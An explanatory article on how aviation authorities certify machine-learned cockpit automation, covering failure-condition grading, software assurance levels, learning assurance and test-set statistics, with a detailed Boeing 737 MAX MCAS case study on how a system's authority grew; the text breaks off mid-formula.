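# Certifying Learned Cockpit Automation That Has Broad Control of the Aircraft

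## How aircraft systems are certified, and what a learned component changes

In aircraft certification, a public authority decides whether an aircraft design is safe enough to enter service. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. A manufacturer applies for a type certificate, which covers the design, and each aircraft built to that design then gets its own airworthiness certificate. Anyone who later wants to change the design, for instance by installing new avionics, needs approval for the change. The applicant has to produce the evidence at every stage, and the authority accepts or rejects it.

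Learned cockpit automation is software whose behaviour comes from training. Engineers fit a model, usually a neural network, to example data, or let it improve by trial and error in a simulator. The finished model performs a task, such as finding a runway in a camera image, without anyone having programmed the steps line by line. Passenger aircraft carry little such software so far. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) stated that commercial aircraft carried no AI components, although the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from the same year, lists ACAS X, the newest collision-avoidance standard, as a partial exception because it uses risk models derived from machine learning. A dedicated certification standard is still in preparation. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, a preprint from June 2026, the European standards body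 EUROCAE was aiming to publish its document ED-324 in December 2026, and EASA had published proposed guidance. Meanwhile, the authorities work from rules written for conventional systems, which shape what they can require of a learned one.

### Failure conditions and the single-failure rule

The central American rule on systems in large passenger aeroplanes is section 25.1309 of the federal airworthiness code, and EASA has a counterpart under the same number. The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one accepted way of complying, though applicants may propose others. The method starts from failure conditions, which are the effects of a failure or error on the aircraft and the people in or near it, given the phase of flight and the weather. The applicant goes through the aircraft's functions, works out what follows if each one stops or malfunctions, and grades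 the severity of the result. The FAA sets an allowed probability for each grade, averaged per hour of flight.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or rise in workload, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
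| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too stretched to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

A complex system can still have failures that are easy to grade by severity. The FAA gives the example of a device that predicts windshear. Its software may be complex, but it has only a few kinds of failure: false alerts, misleading information and loss of the warning. Grading gets harder as one system takes on more functions. Failure conditions that are minor or major on their own may be hazardous or catastrophic in combination, so the FAA wants applicants to examine each function together with the others that the same system performs. A system that commands thrust, flight controls and brakes has many combinations to examine.

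A catastrophic failure condition must have a low probability, and no single failure may cause it. Applicants must assume that any single element can fail on any flight, however reliable it is. The FAA allows a narrow exception for failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree will not happen, but it forbids applicants from using probabilities to argue for that exception. Several failures count as one unless the applicant can show that they are independent. If two flight computers share a power supply, for example, losing that supply counts as a single failure even though it disables both. The FAA also lists design errors among the common causes, meaning those that can make several components fail together, so a second copy of the same neural network offers no protection against a mistake learned in training, because both copies contain it.

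### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to Concorde, and it rests on rough numbers. In the 1960s the British Civil Aviation Authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that systems accounted for a tenth of them. It reasoned that systems on the new aircraft should do better than that, which gave all of them together a budget of one severe accident in ten million hours. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft to check the total turned out to be onerous. The authority therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

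10⁻⁶ (severe accidents per hour) × 1/10 (share due to systems) ÷ 100 (failure conditions) = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The figure of 100 catastrophic failure conditions is an assumption made for convenience. If an aircraft had 300, each exactly at its limit, every one would pass, but their combined probability would be three times the budget. Automation with broad control could plausibly add more such conditions.

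A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would log 90 million hours. If a failure condition has a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the expected number of occurrences in that time is 0.09. This fits the FAA's verbal definition of "extremely improbable", which is an event not anticipated during the entire life of all aircraft of the type. With a hundred such conditions, all at the limit, the expected number of accidents would be nine. The FAA says that the figures are not accident-rate goals, and that the safety achieved in service with them, together with fail-safe design, has remained acceptable. It also does not accept the number as sufficient where experience indicates that the failure condition can occur.

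Engineers usually reach 10⁻⁹ by multiplying the probabilities of separate faults. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden fault is present with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and a second fault, which would be catastrophic in combination with the first, occurs once in a million hours. The product is 10⁻⁹ per hour. This calculation works only if the two faults are independent and each has a failure rate. Pumps and relays have such rates because they wear out and operators keep records of their failures.

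### Why software gets a level instead of a probability

Software does not wear out, but any mistake in a program is present from delivery in every aircraft that carries it, and appears whenever the inputs trigger it. The FAA therefore distinguishes a failure, in which a part no longer functions as intended, from an error, such as a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. Errors may cause failures but do not count as failures, and calculations of how often parts wear out or break do not include them.

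Even a simple function can have too many possible inputs for developers to verify it by testing every case. A function that reads just two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than half a million years. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible or impractical for complex or highly integrated systems, and it lets applicants use development assurance instead. Development assurance is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected their errors.

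The amount of assurance work depends on how severe the consequences of a failure could be. Development assurance levels (DALs) run from A, for software or hardware whose failure could be catastrophic, through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E (no safety effect). Two recommended practices from SAE International, an engineering standards body, cover the earlier steps. ARP4761 covers the safety assessment that identifies failure conditions and grades their severity. ARP4754 covers development of the whole system, including how engineers assign requirements and levels to individual items of hardware and software.

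A system's assurance level depends on how it is used, regardless of the technology. Luettig and colleagues illustrate this with ADIMA, a small neural-network system that uses electrical measurements to recognise what kind of lamp is on a circuit. They assign it level D for cabin lighting and level A for emergency lighting. The level also depends on the type of aircraft. The FAA says that for small uncrewed aircraft, level D may be appropriate even for a system that could lead to loss of control.

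The working document for software is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. Its first version appeared in 1982, and a joint American and European committee finished the current one in 2011. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, it is an accepted means of compliance, and the applicant should satisfy every objective for the software's assigned level. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, a vendor's summary, counts 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. The failure rates it prints beside the levels limit how often the failure condition may occur, and meeting all 71 objectives does not show that a program goes wrong less than once in a billion hours.

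At level D the developers plan their work, write high-level requirements stating what the software must do, test the finished program against them and keep every version under control. Level C adds low-level requirements, which are detailed enough that a programmer can write code from them without further information. Reviewers check the source code against these, and the tests have to execute every statement. At level B the tests must also take every decision in the code both ways, and someone other than the developer must do more of the checking. At level A the tests must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. The step from D to C adds 36 objectives, by far the most of any step, largely because of the low-level requirements.

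Each requirement must be traceable to the lines of code that implement it, the test cases for that code and the results of those tests (*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, 2023). Each line of code must also be traceable to a requirement. A reviewer can follow these links forwards to find requirements that the programmers missed, and backwards to find code that no requirement calls for. Tracing cannot show whether the requirements themselves are right, so a program can meet all of them and still be wrong. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), which reconstructs the argument implicit in DO-178C for NASA and the FAA, observes that this argument ultimately relies on the system requirements and on a separate safety process.

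### A camera that finds the runway

Suppose a camera in the nose of an aircraft feeds a neural network, which reports where the runway is in the image. An ordinary program then turns that position into landing guidance.

An ordinary program might be required to show an alert when the aircraft is below 200 feet and more than 20 metres to the side of the centreline. A programmer implements this with two comparisons, and a tester tries 19, 20 and 21 metres at heights just above and just below 200 feet. A reviewer can point to the line of code and name the requirement it implements.

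Engineers can still write a high-level requirement for the network, such as marking the four corners of the runway to within a set number of pixels, in daylight and within three nautical miles. They can test this on recorded approaches. But no one knows how to write the lower-level requirement, the rule that distinguishes the pixels of a runway from those of a road or a canal. Training supplies that rule as thousands or millions of weights, the numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs. According to the FAA, the learned model itself takes the place of the lower-level requirements, and the links to the levels above are broken. Engineers can trace the code that does the multiplying only as far as the definition of the network, and no requirement explains why a particular weight is 0.017 and not 0.018.

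A neural network is hard to trace in either direction between requirements and code. Nobody can point to the part of the network that copes with a wet runway at dusk, so inspection cannot show that any part does. The network may also have learned a rule that no requirement asked for. If nearly all the runways in the training pictures had grass beside them, it may have come to rely on the grass, and a code review would not reveal this. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, attributes such unexpected behaviour to biased or mislabelled data and inadequate training, among other causes. Measuring how much of the code the tests have executed no longer helps much either, because a typical image network runs the same arithmetic for every picture. A handful of pictures can exercise practically all the code, but the tester learns little from them about how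 the network will handle other runways.

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) describes a workflow for level D software that treats the trained model as the low-level requirements. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so the missing trace violates nothing. The reasoning is sound, but it works only because level D does not require examining the software's internals. At level C, the same network would have to meet the objectives it avoided at level D. Cockpit automation with broad control will seldom qualify for level D, because its failure conditions will seldom be merely minor.

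Once training is over, the runway camera's network is a fixed function that gives the same four corners every time it sees the same image. The FAA also describes such models as fixed and deterministic. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* argues that repeated tests cannot verify a system whose output is "non-deterministic by design", but this seems mistaken for the runway camera. The engineers can repeat a test, but they lack a detailed specification from which to argue about the images they did not test.

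The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for models of this kind, but it finds the existing guidance on software and complex hardware inadequate. The regulations require a system to perform its intended function and its designers to mitigate failures to an acceptable level. The replacement for the broken trace is called learning assurance, and it consists broadly of evidence about the data, the training process and the finished model. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) reports this division of the evidence, which comes from a joint project of EASA and the company Daedalean on a runway detector much like the one imagined here.

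### Frozen models and models that keep learning

All of this assumes that the network does not change after approval. The FAA calls such a model "learned AI" and one that keeps changing in service "learning AI". In plainer terms, these are frozen and continually learning models.

A frozen model fits the existing certification pattern. The applicant completes the assurance work before service, the authority approves one version, and that version is monitored in service like other equipment. The manufacturer may collect flight data and train a better version on it, but the new version has to go through assurance again, which limits how often the model can be updated. Even with its weights unchanged, the camera system could perform worse if airports changed their runway markings or lighting, and the FAA would handle that under the continued operational safety programme that covers every aircraft.

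If a model keeps learning in service, the authority has no fixed version to approve. The version its engineers examined may have changed after the first flight, and a fleet of 500 aircraft learning separately would soon contain 500 different systems. Since nobody can qualify each version, the applicant would have to provide assurance about the learning process itself, including what happens when the model learns something false or gets worse at a task it once did well. The FAA treats this as a research subject and thinks it may require new regulations, perhaps with recurrent certification.

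### Who decides, who acts and who oversees

A development assurance level reflects how much harm a failure could do. EASA adds a second scale for how work is divided between people and the machine. In a 2024 concept paper, it distinguishes Level 1 (assistance to the human), Level 2 (human-AI teaming) and Level 3 (advanced automation), each divided into two sublevels.

| EASA level | Who decides | Who acts | Who oversees |
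| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1A | The pilot, using information that the system gathers or analyses | The pilot | The pilot |
| 1B | The pilot, with the system suggesting options | The pilot | The pilot |
| 2A | The pilot directs the decision | The system | The pilot, who can override everything |
| 2B | The system, sharing the task with the pilot | The system, with the pilot able to take over | The pilot, as supervisor |
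| 3A | The system | The system | A person who steps in when an alert calls for it |
| 3B | The system | The system | Nobody during the operation |

The 2024 paper contains objectives for Levels 1 and 2 only, and EASA planned to take up Level 3 in a later document.

The FAA dislikes the idea of human-AI teaming. One principle in its roadmap is to treat AI as an algorithm or computer, never as a human, so AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot. When automation takes over a task from the crew, responsibility shifts to the designer, and calling the system a colleague obscures who is responsible for what. A pilot who thinks of it as a colleague may also wrongly expect it to fail as a person would. The disagreement is partly about vocabulary, but it matters for Level 2B, where the pilot and system share a task. Under the FAA's approach, the designer must still assign each part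 of that task either to a person as a responsibility or to the system as a requirement.

EASA's levels don't specify how much of the aircraft a system can control. Under a pilot's supervision, software that tunes the radios and software that flies the approach could both be Level 2B, though their failure conditions could be near opposite ends of the table. If the runway camera's network only draws a box on a display for a pilot who can see the runway anyway, a wrong answer may have only minor effects. The same wrong answer from the same network, with the same weights, could destroy the aircraft if the network were connected to the flight controls during a landing in fog, a few feet above the ground.

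## Authority: what a system can command, and how far

The runway camera's network gains authority when it goes from driving a display to landing the aircraft in fog. A system's authority consists of the controls it can move, how far and how fast it can move them, how often it can repeat a command, the phases of flight in which it can act, and the pilot's ability to stop it. Engineers can determine most of this from the design before they consider what might go wrong. For example, a device might be able to move the rudder three degrees to either side, at up to 20 degrees per second, from take-off to landing, and have a switch that turns it off.

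Authority is easy to confuse with scope, autonomy and criticality. Scope is the range of tasks and conditions for which the regulator has approved a system. An altitude-hold function approved for every route in the world has wide scope but limited authority, because it controls little besides pitch.

Autonomy concerns who decides. The device on the rudder is highly autonomous because it makes thousands of small corrections per flight without anyone's approval, but it cannot do much. When EASA separates its Level 2 from its Level 3, it uses "authority" to mean autonomy, that is, how far a system may decide and act without a person in charge.

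Criticality is the severity of the harm if the system fails, and it sets the development assurance level. It depends on the system's authority and on circumstances, since three degrees of rudder matter more just above a runway than at cruising altitude. An engineer can raise a system's authority by changing one number in a table, but the assessed criticality does not change until someone redoes the assessment.

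### Four systems compared

The table applies the definition to typical designs, whose details vary between aircraft.

| System | Controls it reaches | Size and repetition of commands | When it can act | Pilot's power to stop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yaw damper | Rudder | A few degrees, continuously | Nearly the whole flight | A switch, or pressure on the pedals |
| Emergency landing system | Flight controls, engine power, brakes | Full range, as often as needed | From activation until the aircraft stops | A switch, if anyone aboard can fly |
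| Learned runway detector feeding an autopilot | None directly | Whatever the autopilot allows | Approach and landing | Disconnecting the autopilot |
| Envelope protection | Mainly the pitch and roll controls | As much as it takes to stay within a limit | When sensors put the aircraft near a limit | None through the ordinary controls |

A yaw damper makes small rudder movements to cancel the side-to-side swinging that swept-wing aircraft are prone to. It issues commands constantly, but the repetition does not increase its authority, because each command starts from the position the pilot has set and the actuator can travel only a few degrees from there. Repetition does increase authority when each command starts where the last one ended, as with a trim motor that runs for a few seconds, stops and runs again.

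An emergency landing system takes over when the pilot of a small aircraft collapses. Once a passenger presses a button or the system activates itself, it picks an airport, flies there, lands and brakes to a stop. It has nearly full authority for a single task. Its rare use may justify easier requirements in some respects, but a mistaken activation during a normal approach would give it the same control of the aircraft. The off switch offers less protection than the table indicates, because the passengers who would have to use it cannot fly the aircraft.

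The runway detector has authority over the aircraft's path because the autopilot acts on its output, even though the detector does not move the controls itself. A definition that counted only direct commands would miss this authority. Suppose the detector mistakes a parallel taxiway, 150 metres to one side, for the runway. The autopilot makes a series of gentle turns, each within its limits, and lines up with the taxiway. The detector's authority extends as far as the autopilot will follow its output, so checks in the autopilot reduce it. If the autopilot compared the reported position with satellite navigation and rejected differences of more than 50 metres, the detector could no longer lead the aircraft to the taxiway.

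Envelope protection keeps an aircraft within limits of speed, bank or angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Beyond a certain angle of attack, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. On some airliners, the computers prevent the aircraft from exceeding that angle even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. The protection should rarely need to act, but a limit on when a system can act is only as reliable as the measurements that trigger it. A false sensor reading can activate the protection in ordinary flight and override a pilot who is doing nothing wrong.

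### How MCAS gained authority

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) of the Boeing 737 MAX had no learned component. On two flights, it followed the rules engineers had written for it in response to false sensor readings. Both aircraft crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. During development, Boeing had increased MCAS's authority without adequately updating the safety assessment.

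Several official bodies examined how this happened. The FAA commissioned *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) from the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, published *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Indonesia's accident investigator, KNKT, wrote the final report on the Lion Air crash.

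The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG, and their redesigned housings tend to push the nose up at high angles of attack. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large tail surface that pilots adjust, or trim, so that the aircraft holds its attitude without pressure on the control column. The column moves the elevators, smaller surfaces hinged to the stabiliser's rear edge. MCAS could activate only when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were up and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold.

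Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. Flight tests then revealed unacceptable behaviour near the stall at low speed, and in March 2016 Boeing decided to extend MCAS to those conditions. Air pushes less hard on the tail at low speed, so the stabiliser has to move further for the same effect. The limit on stabiliser movement per activation rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, according to a Seattle Times article on the Indonesian report, reposted in the forum thread *MAX's Return Delayed by FAA Reevaluation of 737 Safety Procedures*. AirInsight quotes the 2.5-degree figure from the report itself.

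MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds, one to notice the problem and three to react, during which the stabiliser would move 1.08 degrees. MCAS would have reached its original limit of 0.6 degrees in 2.2 seconds and stopped before the pilot's assumed response. The later limit took just over nine seconds to reach, so a false activation would stay small only if the pilot responded promptly.

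The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the assumed response times, which come from guidance for test pilots who know what failure to expect. It also criticised a test of how the aircraft handled when out of trim. The test allowed for three seconds of trim at 0.2 degrees per second, but MCAS trimmed faster and could run for about three times as long.

The limit of 2.5 degrees applied to each activation separately. If a pilot used the trim switches and the measured angle stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later. If the pilot trimmed back only 1.5 of the 2.5 degrees each time, the aircraft would be one degree further out of trim after every cycle, and four degrees out after four cycles. Boeing assumed that the crew would fully restore the trim after each activation, so it concluded that repeated false activations were no worse than a single one.

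### One sensor and a "major" hazard

One false reading could start the sequence because MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft had one on each side, and did not compare the two. The rule for modified aircraft required Boeing to examine each change and the areas it affected. The sensors were the same as on the 737 NG and were not affected by the changes, so the rule did not require Boeing to examine them. But through MCAS, readings from a sensor near the nose could now move the tail, much as the runway detector's output steers the aircraft through the autopilot. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that examinations of modified aircraft also cover areas "affecting a change".

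Boeing graded a false activation of MCAS in the normal flight envelope as major, even if the system ran to its limit. If Boeing had graded it as catastrophic, the single-failure rule would have excluded a design that depended on one sensor. Boeing gave the NTSB three reasons for this grade. Pilots would readily notice the moving trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier column. They could return to level flight with the column alone or with trim. They would also recognise continuous nose-down trim as a runaway stabiliser, for which they had a procedure. All three reasons depend on the pilot being able to stop the system, and the third fits MCAS poorly because its commands came in bursts with pauses between them.

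Boeing classified another MCAS failure condition as hazardous, which allows a probability of up to 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. To meet that limit, it multiplied the fault's probability by 10⁻³, the assumed probability that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight envelope. The fault itself could then have a probability as high as 10⁻⁴ per hour. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that this factor was meant for choosing flight tests and was not a standard way of complying with section 25.1309.

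A study of combined failures could have exposed the weakness, but for the angle-of-attack sensors Boeing had analysed only the worst case, with one sensor lost and the other wrong. It had already graded that case as catastrophic, so it did not update the study when it added MCAS. Boeing did not examine the milder case of one wrong sensor, which occurred on both accident flights.

### The accident flights

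On Lion Air 610, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. As the aircraft rotated for take-off, the captain's stick shaker began vibrating the control column to warn of a stall. The speed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds and the crew trimmed it back. After the crew briefly extended the flaps and then retracted them, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few activations.

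According to Indonesia's *2018 035 PK LQP Final Report*, a cockpit message should appear when the two sensors differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. The Anchorage Daily News reported in *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) that the crew did not see the message because a software bug limited it to aircraft with an optional feature that Lion Air had not bought.

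Another crew had encountered the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. The captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim, turned it back on, saw the problem return and disconnected it again. The crew flew on with manual trim and landed safely.

The Ethiopian crew also appear to have used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. They could then trim only with a hand-turned wheel, which gets harder to turn as speed rises and the aircraft gets further out of trim. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief nose-up inputs from the electric trim, which suggests that the switches were on again, and MCAS activated five seconds later.

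So pilots could stop MCAS, and one crew did. But Boeing's published crew manual did not describe it, and a sensor fault produced several other warnings at the same time. Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser's movement without the stick shaker or the disagreeing instruments. An override that counts as available under the definition may not help a crew much if they do not know what they are overriding.

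### Where the reviews disagree

The investigators give different accounts of how far Boeing tested a false activation of MCAS. Boeing told the NTSB that pilots had assessed it in a simulator up to its maximum authority. According to the Anchorage Daily News, KNKT found that Boeing had considered only three seconds of activation, or 0.81 degrees. AirlineRatings, also summarising KNKT, adds that Boeing did not test the full 2.5 degrees or repeated activations because the hazard was classified as only major. If so, Boeing left out the tests most likely to show that this classification was wrong.

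KNKT's figure is plausible, since three seconds at 0.27 degrees per second gives exactly 0.81 degrees, and the NTSB was passing on Boeing's account. The two versions might also refer to different tests. The more important gap is that neither describes a test in which pilots faced a sensor fault with all its warnings.

The reviews also differ on what followed the 2016 change. According to the NTSB, pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a motion simulator and the hazard grade did not change. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the system safety assessment covered the MCAS requirements only up to Revision C, which contained only high-speed values. Boeing added the low-speed values in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The panel saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing had judged high speed to be the critical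 case and considered an update unnecessary. A simulator session may well have taken place, but it would not replace a new analysis of what could trigger MCAS and how often.

Responsibility is harder to settle. According to HSToday, the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that weaknesses in FAA guidance led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (AIN, 2020) says the Inspector General also faulted Boeing for not submitting documents on the system's greater power to lower the nose. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the FAA representative who approved the changes told investigators that nobody had mentioned the ones made to MCAS, while FAA flight-test staff knew of the system's increased range.

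The Joint Authorities Technical Review likewise found that the rule for modified aircraft had been followed, but it listed many ways Boeing's development process fell short of ARP4754A. Both findings can be true because Boeing presented MCAS in fragments across revisions of older documents, and the process did not require anyone to assess it as one function. The panel thought that fully informed FAA specialists would probably have demanded a separate paper on this new use of the stabiliser, and that the paper would likely have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevators.

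The *Preliminary Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as its first two safety issues. The redesign reduced MCAS's authority on both counts. According to Boeing, MCAS now activates only if both sensors agree, responds only once to a false reading, and never commands more than the pilot can override with the column. This limit no longer depends on the pilot reacting quickly. The evidence on pilots' reaction times remained in dispute, however, because staff of the Senate Commerce Committee alleged that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of them during recertification.

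### Current projects

The authority of learned components could grow with even less notice, because a manufacturer could connect an approved runway detector to another control without changing any of its weights. Most of the projects that developers have publicly described so far give their learned parts little direct command. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports on a conference panel where three companies described their own work, and EASA's 2024 paper tries out its guidance on use cases that include projects from Daedalean and Boeing.

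| Project | Learned part | Authority | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collins Aerospace, cruise altitude | Calculation of the best altitude | None, if a pilot enters the result | Over a year of work with the FAA to test the route to certification (2025) |
| uAvionix, traffic detection | Recognition of other aircraft in camera images | None, if a pilot decides how to respond | Training data from more than 17,000 airborne encounters (2025) |
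| Daedalean, visual landing guidance | Runway detection | Indirect, through whoever or whatever follows the guidance | Use case in EASA's guidance (2024) |
| Joby Aviation, automatic taxi | Obstacle detection | Stops the aircraft on the ground | Demonstrated (2025) |

EASA's use cases include an automatic taxi system from Boeing, but inclusion does not mean that EASA has approved the system. None of the companies on the panel claimed to have a certified learned system that controls an aircraft's flight path.

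Joby's taxi function has the most direct authority in the table. In a demonstration, it stopped the aircraft for an unexpected object without any action by the pilot. A false alarm at taxiing speed causes little more than a delay. If Joby let the same detector apply the same brakes during take-off, a false alarm just before lift-off could send the aircraft off the end of the runway.

In its 2024 paper, EASA also initially caps the assurance level of learned components, citing limited experience. It will accept components trained on labelled examples only if none of their parts needs development assurance level A or B, and components trained on unlabelled data only at level D. It left training by trial and error to a later edition. A learned part that could cause a catastrophe by itself therefore cannot be approved under the paper, however good the evidence for it.

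Systems meant to replace the pilot have the most authority. Merlin and Reliable Robotics are developing automation to do the pilot's work in existing aircraft. Such a system needs command of nearly every control from departure to arrival, and if nobody is on board to take over, stopping it depends on a radio link or another machine. Some of the software may be learned, but it need not be, since engineers can write out rules for flying an aircraft, as they have done for autopilots for decades.

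Joby's name for its automation, "Super Pilot", is misleading. The company's representative told the panel that only navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness use machine learning. The other functions use conventional software. A developer that uses no machine learning can still trace requirements to code, but it must reassess the hazards every time the system gains authority, as Boeing had to with MCAS.

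## Learning assurance: the evidence that replaces tracing code to requirements

Learning assurance is the planned work done in place of tracing requirements to weights. EASA defines its aim as showing that a learned component performs as required, including on inputs it was not trained on (generalisation) and on disturbed or unusual inputs (robustness).

Conventional development follows a V, down from requirements to code and back up through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA's process for learning assurance joins two Vs into a W. In the first V, engineers write requirements, collect data, train the model and test it on the computers where they trained it. In the second, they convert the trained model for the aircraft's computer and test it again there. If they get a poor result at any point, they return to an earlier step, so they usually repeat parts of the W many times.

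### Requirements, data and training

The requirements for the runway camera cover how accurately and quickly the network must locate the corners and the conditions in which it has to work, including blur from vibration. They also set standards for the data, such as the accuracy of the labels. Specialists review the requirements for gaps, but they may not think of every condition. If they forget runways that are closed for repair and marked with a painted cross, the training pictures and tests will probably omit these runways too, because engineers use the requirements to choose both.

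The engineers then collect pictures, and annotators mark the corners of the runway in each one. The engineers use a training set to fit the weights and a validation set to choose between versions of the network, and they hold back a test set for the final check. This step produces a record that links every picture to its source, and checks of the labels. These checks find scattered mistakes more easily than consistent ones. Suppose the annotators always mark the end of the paving, although on some runways aircraft may touch down only further along. The network will learn the wrong corners for those runways, but it will still score well on the test set because the same people labelled it.

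For safety-related uses, EASA wants the test set to share no data points with the training and validation sets. A literal reading would allow one frame of an approach in the training set and the next frame, a tenth of a second later, in the test set. The two frames are almost identical, so the network could do well on the second by memorizing the first. It is safer to assign each approach, or each airport, entirely to one set.

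Engineers record the network's structure, settings and progress during training. They also have to show that training is stable, meaning that slightly different data or starting weights produce a similar network. This rules out a lucky result, but stable training can still produce the same error every time, such as a network that relies on the grass beside the runway.

The engineers then verify the trained model. They measure its accuracy on the test set, add noise to the pictures, and try fog, snow and inputs from outside the intended conditions. They also search for small changes to a picture that make the network fail. EASA wants the accuracy tests to cover every pair of operating conditions, but a network could pass these tests and still fail when three conditions occur together, such as a wet runway, low sun and fresh paint. Mathematical proofs could in principle cover such cases, but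 EASA considers current methods limited to small regions around particular inputs.

### How much a test set can prove

A test set is a sample, so the error rate measured on it differs somewhat from the true one. The true error rate R is the share of wrong answers the network would give over all the pictures it could meet in service, in the proportions in which it would meet them. If R̂ is the error rate on n independent test pictures, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two differ by more than a tolerance ε:

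P(|R̂ − R| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

If δ is the chance of being wrong that the engineers will accept, the number of pictures they need is:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a tolerance of 0.01 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), n is about 18,400. If the network gets 2% of those pictures wrong, the engineers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is between 1% and 3%.

Every tenfold reduction in the tolerance requires a hundred times as many pictures. A tolerance of 0.001 takes 1.8 million, and one of 10⁻⁵ takes 18 billion. Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the number required when errors are very rare. If the network makes no errors in the test, a sharper calculation reduces the 18 billion to about 300,000, but supporting an error rate of 10⁻⁹ still takes three billion cases without an error. The units also differ, because the test measures errors per picture while the FAA's limits apply to failure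 conditions per flight hour.

The formula assumes that the engineers finalized the network before they looked at the test results. If they test 100 candidates on the same pictures and keep the best, its score may be partly luck. Allowing for this raises the requirement from 18,400 to about 41,500 pictures, provided they chose all the candidates before testing. If they look at the failures, retrain and test again, even that allowance is not enough. EASA warns that improving the model after a test may invalidate the test set, in which case the engineers need a new one.

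EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, which is a limit on how much worse the model may do in service than in development. One classical bound depends on the complexity of the model, which theorists express as its VC dimension, d. For N training examples, the gap between the error in training and the error in service is, with probability 1 − δ, less than:

√[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

With d at one million and a million training pictures, the formula gives a gap of up to 0.83, which is almost uninformative because an error rate must lie between 0 and 1. Reducing the gap to 0.01 would take about 120 billion pictures. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for large networks and points to bounds based on a large test set instead.

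Successive camera frames from an approach are not independent cases, because they show the same runway in the same light. If the network fails on one frame because the paving is unusually pale, it will probably fail on most of the others. A one-minute approach at ten frames per second yields 600 frames, so 31 approaches would provide more than the required 18,400. But in the extreme case, where all the frames of an approach succeed or fail together, the engineers have only 31 independent cases, and the tolerance grows from 0.01 to 0.24.

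### From errors per image to failures per landing

A safety assessment limits how often a system may fail, but the engineers who train the network need a limit on errors per image. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives the second limit from the first for an emergency braking system that warns taxiing pilots of "No Entry" signs.

The safety assessment allows 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight for missed signs. Pai halves this to allow for an average of two signs on a four-hour flight, so the system may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. The network examines 12 successive pictures, and ordinary software confirms the sign if at least six contain a detection. The system therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If each picture has the same miss probability p and the misses are independent, the probability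 of failure is:

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12

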